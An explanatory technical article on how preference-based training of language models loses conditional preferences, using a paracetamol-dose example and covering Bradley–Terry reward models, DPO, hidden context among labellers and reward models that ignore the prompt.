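# Conditional caveats lost in preference-based training of language models

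## Conditional preferences and how preference training works

Preference-based training uses people's judgements of a language model's answers to shape its future answers. Many of those judgements hold only in certain circumstances. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, give the example of a user who tells an assistant, "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." This instruction contains a behaviour (leave out emojis) and a condition (the text is an email to the boss). An assistant that learns the behaviour without the condition leaves emojis out of everything it writes, including a birthday message to the user's sister.

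This failure is usually called over-generalisation, meaning that the model shows a trained behaviour where its condition does not hold. In another of Stephan and colleagues' examples, the feedback is to answer specific Python coding questions with code alone. A request to write a basic queue class in Python is in-scope because the condition holds. A question about good C++ libraries for trees is near-scope because it resembles the in-scope prompts, but a code-only reply would be wrong. A question about when the Haitian revolution began is out-of-scope because it is unrelated to the feedback.

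### The training pipeline

After pretraining, a language model does little more than continue text. Developers first fine-tune it on example answers so that it responds to questions in the expected form, and then use people's preferences to push it towards better responses. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this second step as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Such preferences tend to depend on who is asking. By 2026, preference training is one part of a longer process. Developers also run reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and the leading labs go through many rounds of training.

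The preference step still resembles the one OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors as labellers. For each prompt, a labeller ranked four to nine responses from the model. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs, and one of nine yields 36. Each pair becomes a comparison consisting of the prompt, two responses, and a label recording which response is better. The dataset covered about 33,000 training prompts, most of them from customers of OpenAI's programming interface. The labellers were not those customers, so the researchers asked them to infer as best they could what the person who wrote the prompt had wanted.

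Researchers then use the comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Ouyang and colleagues made theirs by removing the last layer of a fine-tuned language model and training the rest to produce a score. In the final step, the language model, now called the policy, writes responses to a new set of prompts (31,000 in their case). The reward model scores the responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. This step uses no human labels, so the labellers' preferences can reach the policy only through the score.

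### From comparisons to scores

To turn "this one is better" into numbers, most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how scores relate to choices:

P(A ≻ B | x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are two responses to it, and r(x, A) is the reward model's score for A as a response to x. The left-hand side is the probability that a judge prefers A to B. The difference inside the brackets is the reward gap, which the logistic function σ maps to a number between 0 and 1. A judge prefers A 50% of the time when the gap is 0, about 73% when it is 1, and about 88% when it is 2.

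Training looks for scores that make the recorded labels probable. With y⁺ for the response that the labeller preferred and y⁻ for the other, the loss on one comparison is

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

and developers minimise its average over the dataset. If the reward model puts the preferred response ahead by 2, the loss is about 0.13. If it has the two the wrong way round by the same margin, the loss is about 2.13, and the resulting adjustment is much larger. Only the gap enters the formula, so adding the same constant to both scores changes nothing. That looks like a technicality, but it turns out to matter for conditions.

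### From scores to behaviour

A policy that chased the score without limit would drift into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The policy π is trained to make the following quantity as large as possible, on average over prompts and over its own responses:

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

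π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) is the same probability under the starting model. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The number β sets the price of moving: a large β keeps the policy close to where it began.

This problem has an exact solution on paper. The ideal policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r(x, y)/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. For any two responses, it follows that

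π(A | x) / π(B | x) = ( π_ref(A | x) / π_ref(B | x) ) × e^( (r(x, A) − r(x, B)) / β )

Ideal training multiplies the starting model's odds of A over B by a factor that depends only on the reward gap and β. Real training only approximates this.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the same solution to do away with the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, runs the equation backwards. If a reward determines an ideal policy, then a policy implies a reward, namely β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Put that into the Bradley–Terry formula and the prompt-only term cancels, because it appears in both scores. What remains is a loss that developers can apply to the policy directly:

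loss = −log σ( β log( π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ) )

Minimising the DPO loss raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one, measured against the starting model. DPO uses the same comparisons as before, but it needs no scoring network and doesn't sample new responses during training, so it is simpler and takes less compute. Lambert notes that developers of leading models still use methods of this family extensively.

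### What a conditional preference is

Let c(x) equal 1 if some condition holds at prompt x and 0 otherwise. People have a conditional preference between responses A and B when they prefer A wherever c(x) = 1 and B wherever c(x) = 0. The gap between the reward scores, r(x, A) − r(x, B), must then be positive in the first case and negative in the second.

Some real conditions are weaker and don't reverse the preference. The user with the boss may have no view on emojis elsewhere, in which case the gap should shrink to zero outside the condition without changing sign. A reversal is easier to reason about and test, but the argument below covers both cases because the gap has to change with the prompt in each.

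Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, think that in many comparisons, and perhaps most, some further fact could reverse the judgement. They borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who calls a value judgement "basic" if it is meant to apply in all conceivable circumstances and "non-basic" otherwise. In one of their examples, a doctor and a patient may be best served by different answers to a medical question.

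A version of that case will serve as the running example. Someone asks an assistant for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for an adult. Answer W gives the figure and warns that many cold and flu remedies also contain paracetamol, and that anyone who has taken too much should get medical help at once, even if they feel well. Answer N gives only the figure. W is better for lay users, because doubling up by accident is easy and dangerous. Clinicians already know the warning and would have to read past it on a busy ward, so N is better for them. The condition for preferring N is therefore "the user is a clinician". Two prompts that differ only in who is asking form a matched pair, and the better answer changes from one to the other.

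People who evaluate medical AI already treat this difference as part of quality. The National Law Review's *HealthBench*, an article on OpenAI's benchmark of that name, describes 5,000 conversations, each with either an individual user or a health care professional. Physicians wrote the scoring criteria, and one of the benchmark's seven themes is "expertise-tailored communication".

### Why a score for the response alone cannot carry it

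Suppose the reward model's score depends only on the response, so that r(x, y) = g(y). The gap between its scores for W and N is then g(W) − g(N), which is the same for every x. This gap needs to be positive for lay users and negative for clinicians, so no choice of g works for both groups, however many comparisons the developers collect.

Letting the score depend on the prompt as well does not automatically help. Take r(x, y) = f(x) + g(y), where f(x) is some amount that the prompt adds to every response. The gap is

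( f(x) + g(W) ) − ( f(x) + g(N) ) = g(W) − g(N)

and f has gone. Rafailov and colleagues state the general result: two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt imply the same preference probabilities and the same ideal policy. So a reward model can react strongly to the words "I'm a ward pharmacist", shifting every score it gives, and still hold no trace of the condition.

A reward can express a condition only through a term h(x, y) whose value depends on the prompt and the response together, which statisticians would call an interaction. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides the reward in the same way, into a prompt-free reward that stays the same for a given response whatever the prompt, and a prompt-related reward that depends on the combination of the two and can therefore express a condition.

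Some invented scores show how the parts add up:

| Who asks | Score of W | Score of N | Reward gap (W minus N) | Judges preferring W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay user | 2 | −1 | 3 | 95% |
| Clinician | 0 | 1 | −1 | 27% |

The gap of 3 is 1 + 2, and the gap of −1 is 1 − 2. The shared 1 is a general preference for warnings, which a response-only score can represent. The 2, which changes sign between the two cases, is the conditional part of the preference.

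Now suppose that the reward model keeps the shared 1 and loses the rest. Say the starting model already treated the two groups differently, choosing W over the other answer for 75% of lay users and 25% of clinicians. With β at 0.5, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds of W by e², or about 7.4, for both groups. Lay users now get the warning 96% of the time, which is an improvement. But clinicians get it 71% of the time, up from 25%, whereas the full scores from the table would have lowered their share to about 4%. The trained policy still treats the two groups differently, but only because the starting model did. Training raised the odds of W for both.

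None of this is a defect in the Bradley–Terry formula, which takes r(x, A) as given and doesn't restrict how the prompt and the response combine. A large neural network can easily represent the interaction between them, but training may not lead it to do so.

### Where the condition can be lost

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) groups the method's difficulties by whether they arise in the human feedback, the reward model, or the policy. A condition can be lost at any of these three stages.

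The condition behind a preference may never enter the data. If a labeller prefers W because they picture a worried parent, the comparison records only the question, the two answers and the preference. The parent is hidden context, a fact that affected the judgement but does not appear in the training data. Another labeller, picturing a nurse, may label the same comparison the other way, and a reward model can then at best learn some average over people it cannot tell apart. Pitis and colleagues represent this in their notation by making the score a function of the user's intent and the response, with the prompt only partially specifying the intent.

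Alternatively, the prompt states the condition explicitly, but the reward model's score doesn't reflect it. A score that depends mostly on the response can fit many comparisons if the same two responses are rarely compared under different prompts.

Policy training can also spread the behaviour beyond its condition, even when the reward model gets both cases right. Each update changes weights that the policy uses for every prompt, so an update that makes warnings more likely for lay users can make them more likely for clinicians too. The exact solution given earlier does not capture this effect because it treats each prompt separately. DPO has no separate reward model to inspect, so a failure to detect the condition and a failure to confine the behaviour both happen inside the policy.

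These failures look the same to the clinician, who gets an unwanted warning in each case, but they need different fixes. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind will not help if none of them records who was asking. Nor will a better reward model fix a policy that overgeneralizes from a correct score.

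## Recording feedback: how a condition disappears from the data

A labeller who picks W over N for the paracetamol question usually has a reason, a particular user in mind and a sense of how much the choice matters, but the comparison records only that W was preferred.

### What a label leaves out

A recorded verdict leaves out the labeller's reason, among other things. Labellers weigh helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity together, then give a single verdict. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) points out that this makes it hard for a model to work out which quality decided the verdict. The problem is worse for a conditional preference, because the condition usually applies to only one of those qualities. A clinician doesn't need W's warning but may still like its clearer layout. If nothing shows that W won because of its warning, nobody can tell later what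 "unless the user is a clinician" applied to.

The label also doesn't record how much the choice mattered. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake in an answer to replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. Nearly everyone would choose the better version in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally large.

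A form with two buttons has no option for "it depends". A labeller who thinks the answer depends on the user has to choose one user to answer for, and the form has no place to record which user they chose.

In Sen's terms, the labeller makes a non-basic judgement (W is better if the user is a layperson), but the dataset stores a basic one (W is better). Besides the medical case, Pitis and colleagues mention technical questions, where the best answer depends on the user's education, and etiquette questions, where it depends on where the user lives. A model can learn the labellers' assumptions about who is asking even if no one wrote them down.

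### How much labellers disagree

If labellers picture different users, they should often disagree, and they do. Pitis and colleagues cite agreement of roughly 65% between human annotators choosing between two responses. Random choices would agree half the time. If every comparison split the population about 77 to 23, two annotators would agree about 65% of the time.

Newer figures are a little higher. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts labelled each of 5,651 comparisons between long research reports. Any two agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed 57.8% of the time. Corrected for chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement ranged from 0.50 for law and regulation down to 0.37 for daily life and 0.35 for the arts.

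Some of this disagreement is milder than it sounds. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators could also call a tie, and in 63% of their disagreements one annotator called a tie and another picked a side. When two annotators picked a side, they mostly picked the same one.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied the causes of disagreement between annotators in two datasets with several labels per comparison, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They selected the cases where annotators picked opposite sides and at least one had more than a slight preference, which made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. They then read samples of these cases and noted the causes, often more than one per case. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Underspecified prompts, where the responses reflected different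 valid interpretations, played a part in 20% and 22%. In 10% of cases from each dataset, the responses were written for readers with different levels of expertise, which is almost exactly the clinician's condition.

Not every disagreement reflects a lost condition, though. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* that many labels record no stable preference. In a public dataset, they found 44 cases where the same person had rated the same exchange more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They attributed 57% of these to "non-attitudes", answers that people give only because someone asked. One annotator rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, and there was clearly no condition behind those ratings. Because the 44 cases were chosen for their inconsistency, the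 57% doesn't estimate how common non-attitudes are among labels in general.

People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side 68.0% of the time. That is close to the rate at which different people agree with each other, although the study is small and the tasks differ. Participants repeated 73.9% of the choices they had first rated "much better" but only 58.6% of those rated "slightly better". A raw disagreement rate therefore combines lost conditions, differences of taste and people's inconsistency with themselves, and doesn't show how much each contributes.

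### Other ways to record a judgement

Allowing ties is the cheapest change to the form. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, fit ties into the usual loss by giving each comparison a number z, which is 1 if the first response is better, 0 if the second is, and 0.5 for a tie:

loss = −z log σ(gap) − (1 − z) log σ(−gap)

A "slightly better" label can take a value in between, such as 0.8. The researchers trained small reward models on the same comparisons with coarser or finer labels and tested them on RewardBench, a separate benchmark. Going from two labels to three raised accuracy from 76.7% to 80.2% for a Llama model and from 82.4% to 85.8% for a Gemma model. Using five labels raised the Llama model's accuracy to 81.0% but did not change the Gemma model's. Accuracy on held-out data similar to the training data hardly changed. A larger reward model supplied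 all the labels, so the results show how much clean grades would help but provide little evidence of how well people grade.

Recording a tie does little to preserve a condition, because the loss at z = 0.5 is exactly the average of the losses at z = 1 and z = 0. A labeller who chooses "tie" because W suits patients and N suits clinicians therefore has the same effect on the reward model as a patient and a clinician who vote for opposite answers, each with half a vote. A labeller who finds both answers equally dull also has the same effect.

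Developers often record how strongly annotators prefer one response over another, then discard that information. According to Liu and colleagues, annotators for Meta's Llama 3 chose among four grades of preference, and the developers merged the top two and discarded comparisons given either of the lower two. One reason to do this is that slight preferences are unstable. But in the paracetamol example the clinicians are the ones with slight preferences, so such a filter could remove their side of the condition entirely.

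Whitfill and Slocum asked people how much they would pay to swap one response for the other. They collected more than 25,000 judgements from five labellers, who reported that naming an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than just choosing a winner. Training then fits the difference in reward between the two responses to the stated amount. On held-out comparisons, the squared error in predicting the amounts was 56% lower than with a model trained on choices alone. A model trained on amounts ought to predict amounts better, so the size of the improvement isn't very informative, but it does show that the amounts contain information the choices lack, though they still don't record who would pay them. Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no algorithm given only better-or-worse labels can always select the model people would most want, because those labels don't record which prompts matter most.

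Free-text reasons recover the quality that decided the choice, but they are slow to write and awkward to train on. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) therefore converts them into separate yes-or-no principles, called binary flexible feedback. The reasons came from a public dataset in which more than 7,000 annotators had written paragraphs about responses. A language model turned each paragraph into items such as "accuracy of information: yes" or "code readability: no", quoting the passage that supported each one. The reward model learns to judge whether a response satisfies a given principle, and its score is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no".

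This model scored 83.6% on RM-Bench and 76.3% on JudgeBench, two tests of reward models, while a Bradley–Terry model trained on similar data scored 78.5% and 68.9%. Part of the advantage came from choosing a suitable principle for each category of test. When "accuracy of information" was the principle throughout, the scores fell to 81.9% and 70.9%, so most of the gain on JudgeBench depended on that choice.

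The conversion also discarded most of the principles. Wang and colleagues began with 1.2 million and kept about 100,000. They dropped the 13.8% that a response had only partly satisfied, and the strictest filter kept a principle only if every other annotator had mentioned something similar. That filter removes eccentric labels, but it also tends to remove conditions. If one annotator of three pictured a nurse and praised N for being quick to read, the filter would remove that praise. When three volunteers checked the extraction, the majority agreed with it in 88.9% of cases, though agreement among the volunteers was only moderate.

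Whoever runs a reward model with yes-or-no principles can restore a condition by hand, for example by scoring answers to lay users on "includes safety warnings" and answers to clinicians on "brevity". They must already know the condition, because the principles describe only the response, not who it was for.

Stating the user's context is the only one of these formats that stores the condition itself. The labeller sees "the user is a hospital pharmacist" next to the question, or writes it down after choosing. People seem to find it easy to judge whether a condition applies when the situation is stated. For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when an assistant should apply a preference it remembers, two annotators read 400 written situations and agreed 99.25% of the time on whether the preference applied. They picked exactly the same set of acceptable replies in only 62.0% of situations. Matching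 a whole set is a much stricter test than agreeing on one comparison, but the gap suggests that people who are told the situation can agree on whether a condition holds and still often disagree about the quality of replies.

The drawback is that someone must decide which facts to record before knowing which ones matter, and W and N now need a label for each kind of user. Pitis and colleagues think the effort may still be worthwhile because they hypothesize that there are fewer relevant contexts than possible answers. They train context-aware reward models on data of this kind.

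### What a reward model learns without the condition

Suppose the dataset contains no such notes. Of the people who ask the paracetamol question, 60% are clinicians who slightly prefer N and 40% are lay users who badly need W. Each person labels the comparison by picking the response that is better for them.

| Who asks | Share of askers | Utility of N | Utility of W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 60% | 1 | 0 |
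| Lay user | 40% | 0 | 10 |
| Average over askers | | 0.6 | 4 |

N wins 60% of the comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model fits this with a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41, in N's favour. Yet W's average utility is 4, while N's is 0.6.

The developers could not have detected the problem from the labels. If lay users needed W only as much as clinicians prefer N (a utility of 1 instead of 10), the average utility of W would drop to 0.4 and N would be the right choice, but every label would stay the same. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove more generally that when some of the context is hidden, no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility, even with unlimited comparisons.

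Policy training then amplifies the majority preference. With β at 0.1, a gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds of N by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A starting model that gave each answer half the time would end up giving N about 98% of the time, to both clinicians and lay users.

The example assumes that people reliably pick the answer they prefer, however slight the preference, but the repeat comparisons above suggest that they waver. If both groups chose with Bradley–Terry probabilities, clinicians would pick N only 73% of the time, while lay users would almost always pick W. N's share would fall to 44%, and W would come out ahead by about 0.25. So when people choose inconsistently, the labels reflect some of the strength of their preferences. This effect soon levels off, and a need of 10 and a need of 1,000 produce nearly identical labels.

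### The Borda count theorem

With more than two possible answers, the result is a known voting rule. Write p(a, b) for the share of judgements that prefer response a to response b across everyone who might label the pair, and set p(a, a) to ½. For a set of n responses to the same prompt, the Borda count of a is

BC(a) = (1/n) Σ_b p(a, b)

where the sum runs over all n responses. It is the average share of judgements that a wins against the set. In elections, the Borda rule gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below them on each ballot, which produces the same order.

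Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry learning ranks responses by Borda count, so r(a) > r(b) exactly when BC(a) > BC(b). The theorem assumes unlimited data, in which every pair appears equally often, and a reward model that can give each response any score.

The idea of the proof is short. At the minimum of the loss, a small change to any one score makes no difference, and for response a this condition works out as

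Σ_b σ( r(a) − r(b) ) = Σ_b p(a, b) = n × BC(a)

The left-hand side is the number of wins that the reward model predicts for a against the whole set, and the right-hand side is the actual number. The left-hand side is the same function of the score for every response, since the set of rivals is fixed. That function increases with the score, so a response with more actual wins must have a higher score. The published proof also allows for a small penalty on large scores, which adds another increasing term but doesn't otherwise change the argument.

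Borda count is the same as majority vote when there are two responses, but adding a third can change the order of W and N. Let V be a vague answer that gives no figure and tells the user to ask a pharmacist. Clinicians rank N first, then W, then V. Lay users rank W first, then V, then N, because V at least sends them to someone who will warn them.

| Answer | Share preferring it to N | Share preferring it to W | Share preferring it to V | Borda count |
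|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| W | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 |
| V | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

W now gets the highest score, although 60% of people still prefer N to it. No one's preference between W and N has changed; the developers have only added V, which no one ranks first. The result happens to be better here, but it depended on which responses the developers sampled. Had lay users ranked N above V, N would have won with a count of 0.70. In that case, a lay labeller who understood the scoring could have helped W by pretending to prefer V to N. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that voting theorists have long known of this incentive to misreport under the Borda rule.

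In this idealised picture, a split among labellers at least narrows the reward gap, but in trained reward models it often doesn't. Zhang and colleagues tested Skywork, a strong 27-billion-parameter reward model, on MultiPref. It gave its favoured response an average probability of 84% on pairs where annotators agreed and 76% on pairs where most annotators called a tie. Zhang and colleagues also trained their own reward models, some on majority votes and some on every individual label. Both kinds favoured one response about as strongly when annotators diverged as when they agreed. This is probably because a network scores an unfamiliar pair from general features, such as length or format, and has no direct record of how people split on it.

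### Mixing helpfulness with harmlessness

Siththaranjan and colleagues used HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, to test the effect of hidden context. Some of its labellers chose the more helpful of two responses, and others chose the less harmful one. Once the two sets of choices are merged, the instruction each labeller followed becomes hidden context.

At first, the prompts often revealed which standard the labeller had used. Most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, while most in the helpfulness part were ordinary requests, and reward models trained on both learned to apply the right standard to each. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard, so that the prompt no longer indicated the standard. These new labels were noisy. When GPT-3.5 applied the same standard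 as the original labeller, the two agreed only 63% of the time. The results below thus describe a condition that the researchers hid on purpose, using noisy labels. The failed first attempt is also evidence that a reward model can learn a condition when the prompts make it this plain.

The researchers then trained reward models from Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters, and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers. Each prompt had one safe response and one harmful one. The jailbreak rate is the share of prompts on which the reward model scores the harmful response higher. Helpfulness accuracy is how often its scores match human labels on ordinary requests.

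| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpful only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmless only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, average score | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, cautious score | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

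The standard model trained on both kinds of label falls between the two specialists. It prefers the harmful response on a quarter of the jailbreak prompts, because those responses are often more "helpful" and half the labels are based on helpfulness.

The other rows show the authors' remedy, distributional preference learning. Instead of one score, the reward model outputs a range of possible utilities for each response. The mean-and-variance version gives each response a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and sets the probability of preferring A to B at

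Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The categorical version spreads probability over ten fixed levels of utility. In both, a wide spread means that people judge the response differently for reasons outside the text. More data of the same kind will not shrink it.

The spread in utility can reveal that something is missing from the data. The researchers computed how much of the variation in utility the visible text explains. For the mean-and-variance model, this share was 0.89 on helpfulness data, 0.77 on harmlessness data and 0.53 on the mixture. For the categorical model, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The share was lowest on the mixture for both models, but the mean-and-variance model's 0.53 on the mixture matches the categorical model's 0.53 on harmlessness data alone, so no single threshold identifies mixed data for both.

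One suggested way to use the spread in training is to give each response a cautious score, the first percentile of its distribution, which penalises responses that some people may judge very badly. With this score, the categorical version cut the jailbreak rate from the standard model's 25.1% to 13.4%, while helpfulness accuracy fell by two points. The improvement came from the caution, since both versions had higher jailbreak rates than the standard model when the score was the average of the distribution.

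Such caution suits jailbreaks, where labellers disagree about a harmful answer and developers know which error to avoid, but it suits the paracetamol question less well. On the utilities given earlier, the worst case for W is a clinician's 0 and the worst case for N is a lay user's 0, so caution favours neither. Subtracting 10 from both of the lay user's utilities lowers N's worst case to −10 and leaves W's at 0, so caution then favours W. The subtraction would not change anyone's choices, so developers cannot use comparisons to determine which set of utilities is right.

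Another limitation is that the method keeps a separate distribution for each response, which, as Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) point out in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, loses track of which group holds which preference from one item to the next. In the paracetamol case, the model could learn that opinions of W and N both vary without learning that the people who need W are the ones N fails. Their alternative keeps a collection of complete reward functions. It repeatedly shuffles the comparisons and goes through them in order. At each comparison, it discards the candidates that get it wrong, unless all the remaining candidates do. Different shuffles therefore favour different groups' views. On the same task, this gave a jailbreak rate of 17.6% with an average score and 15.0% with a cautious one, at about 66% helpfulness accuracy. One of the surviving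 functions might well suit clinicians and another lay users, but a developer would still need some of the user's choices, or some other clue, to know which to use.

### When averaging is good enough

If nothing shows who is asking the paracetamol question, one answer must serve everybody. Some averaging is then unavoidable, and the kind a Bradley–Terry model does is sometimes fine. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the model ranks responses by average utility if hidden context only adds random noise that is independent and identically distributed across responses. Moods and lapses of attention might add noise of this kind, but a condition does not, because it raises the utility of one answer and lowers that of the other. Even so, when both groups care roughly equally, choosing the answer the majority prefers gives the best average result for a single pair.

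The problem arises when the stakes differ. If p is the probability that the user is a clinician, W has the higher average utility whenever 10 × (1 − p) is greater than p, that is, whenever p is below about 91%. An assistant that has to guess should therefore give the warning unless it is very sure that the user is a clinician. But weighting preferences by strength could let a small group with extreme preferences decide the answer for everyone, as Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge.

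The assistant can often ask "Are you a health professional?" instead of guessing. If it then gives each user the right answer, the average utility is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6, compared with 4 for always giving W. The question is worth asking if the delay and annoyance reduce utility by less than 0.6 per user. If only 5% of askers were clinicians, asking would add at most 0.05, and the assistant should just give the warning.

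A hedged answer, which states the condition and lets users apply it themselves, can do nearly as well. Suppose the assistant gives the dose first, then adds a short paragraph that begins "If you are not a health professional", and this answer is worth 0.8 to a clinician and 9.5 to a lay user. The average is 4.28, which is higher than W. The hedged answer is also better than asking if the question lowers the value by more than 0.32.

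Preference data may not reward either habit. Zhang and colleagues found that language models acting as judges tend to pick a clear winner even where people disagree, and that they give lower scores to assistants that ask about an underspecified prompt. A human labeller who has already pictured a user may also mark down the question because it seems like a delay.

Even when the people who trained the reward model did not know the condition, it may appear in the conversation. A user may mention a night shift on the ward, or a hospital may state in its standing instructions to the assistant that every user is a member of staff. If the training data never paired such facts with preferences, the assistant cannot have learned from those labels what to do with them.

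## Why a reward model can ignore a condition stated in the prompt

Suppose the developers have fixed the data so that every paracetamol question states who is asking, and W is labelled better for lay users and N for clinicians. The data now contain everything needed to learn the condition, but the reward model may still fail to learn it, because the training loss can fall substantially without the model using the prompt.

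### How the loss falls without the prompt

The Bradley–Terry loss compares two responses to the same prompt. Mao and colleagues point out that the number of possible responses is far larger than any dataset, so nearly every pair of responses appears only once, with a single prompt. The reward model can lower the loss on that pair just by telling the two responses apart. If every response belongs to one prompt and the labels for each prompt are consistent, some score g(y) that depends only on the response fits the whole dataset perfectly, because it can give each response a number that matches its rank among the responses to the same prompt. A large network can come close to such a score by memorising.

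Unlike memorised scores, general habits help a reward model judge new comparisons. For example, it can favour clear and complete answers, which tend to win whatever the question was. A response also reveals much of its prompt, so anyone who reads W or N can guess that the question was about paracetamol doses. But the response seldom reveals who asked, so a condition about the user is one of the few things for which the reward model needs the prompt.

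Some arithmetic shows how little the loss may suffer if the model never uses it. Take 1,000 comparisons of W and N, 900 from lay users and 100 from clinicians. A response-only score has the same gap d for everyone, and its average loss is

L(d) = −0.9 log σ(d) − 0.1 log σ(−d)

The loss is lowest, at 0.325 nats (using natural logarithms), when σ(d) = 0.9, which means a gap of ln 9, or about 2.20, in W's favour.

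| Lay / clinician comparisons | Best response-only gap | Accuracy of always favouring W | Response-only loss | Loss if the model uses the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 / 100 | 2.20 | 90% | 0.325 | close to 0 |
| 500 / 500 | 0 | 50% | 0.693 | close to 0 |

The model gets every clinician's comparison wrong, but its overall accuracy of 90% would still look excellent, since reward models often score much lower on real preference data.

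The 900/100 dataset still pushes the model to use the condition, but less strongly than the balanced dataset does. Each comparison pushes on the reward gap with a strength of one minus the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. At a gap of 2.20, that is 0.1 for each lay comparison and 0.9 for each clinician comparison. A change that widens the gap for lay users and narrows it for clinicians gets a total push of 900 × 0.1 + 100 × 0.9 = 180. In the balanced dataset, where the gap is 0, each comparison has a strength of 0.5 and the total is 500.

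The network can also remove the remaining loss in other ways. In real data, the 100 clinician comparisons would contain 100 different wordings of N, so the network could fit them as exceptions by memorising quirks of wording, without connecting them to the word "pharmacist".

Balancing the numbers of lay users and clinicians is therefore not enough to make the reward model learn the condition. If the 500 lay comparisons were about one set of drugs and the 500 clinician comparisons about another, the model could still memorise which responses were preferred. The table is based on the stronger assumption that the same W and N appear under both kinds of prompt with opposite labels. A reward model that scores only the response then cannot get its loss below 0.693, and must learn the condition to reduce it further.

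### What happens when the context is removed

In *Lost in the Context*, Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much a reward model depends on everything before the response, which they call the context. They trained a reward model from the eight-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 3.1, using the roughly 161,000 training comparisons in HH-RLHF, many of which are conversations with several turns. They then deleted the context of held-out comparisons bit by bit, starting from the beginning.

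| Share of context deleted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.0% |
| 50% | 71.9% |
| 90% | 68.5% |
| 97% | 61.8% |

The reward model is 72% accurate with the full context and 68.5% accurate with only a tenth of it, while guessing would give 50%. Dou and colleagues conclude that it has learned a shortcut of relying mostly on the response.

However, the reward model may well use the user's latest question and lose little from the deletions because earlier turns seldom matter. The researchers deleted text from the front of the context, and the latest question is at the back. They also split the longer contexts into ten equal parts and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, judge which parts were relevant to choosing between the responses. The relevant parts tended to come towards the end. Going from 90% deleted to 97% lowered the score by 6.6 points, nearly twice the drop from deleting the first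 90%. People who saw only the last tenth might also score a few points lower, but the experiment did not test this.

Even on the milder reading, a reward model may miss a condition stated early in a conversation, because it barely uses that part. This could happen when a user mentions being a ward pharmacist in the first message and asks about paracetamol in the fifth, or when a hospital describes its users in standing instructions at the top.

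A transformer, the type of network behind these models, uses attention to draw on earlier positions in the text. Dou and colleagues also measured the attention weights at the final position, where the model computes its score. Depending on the layer, the five parts of the context together received 5% to 22% of the weight. Most of the rest went to two markers, one at the start of the text and one between the context and the response.

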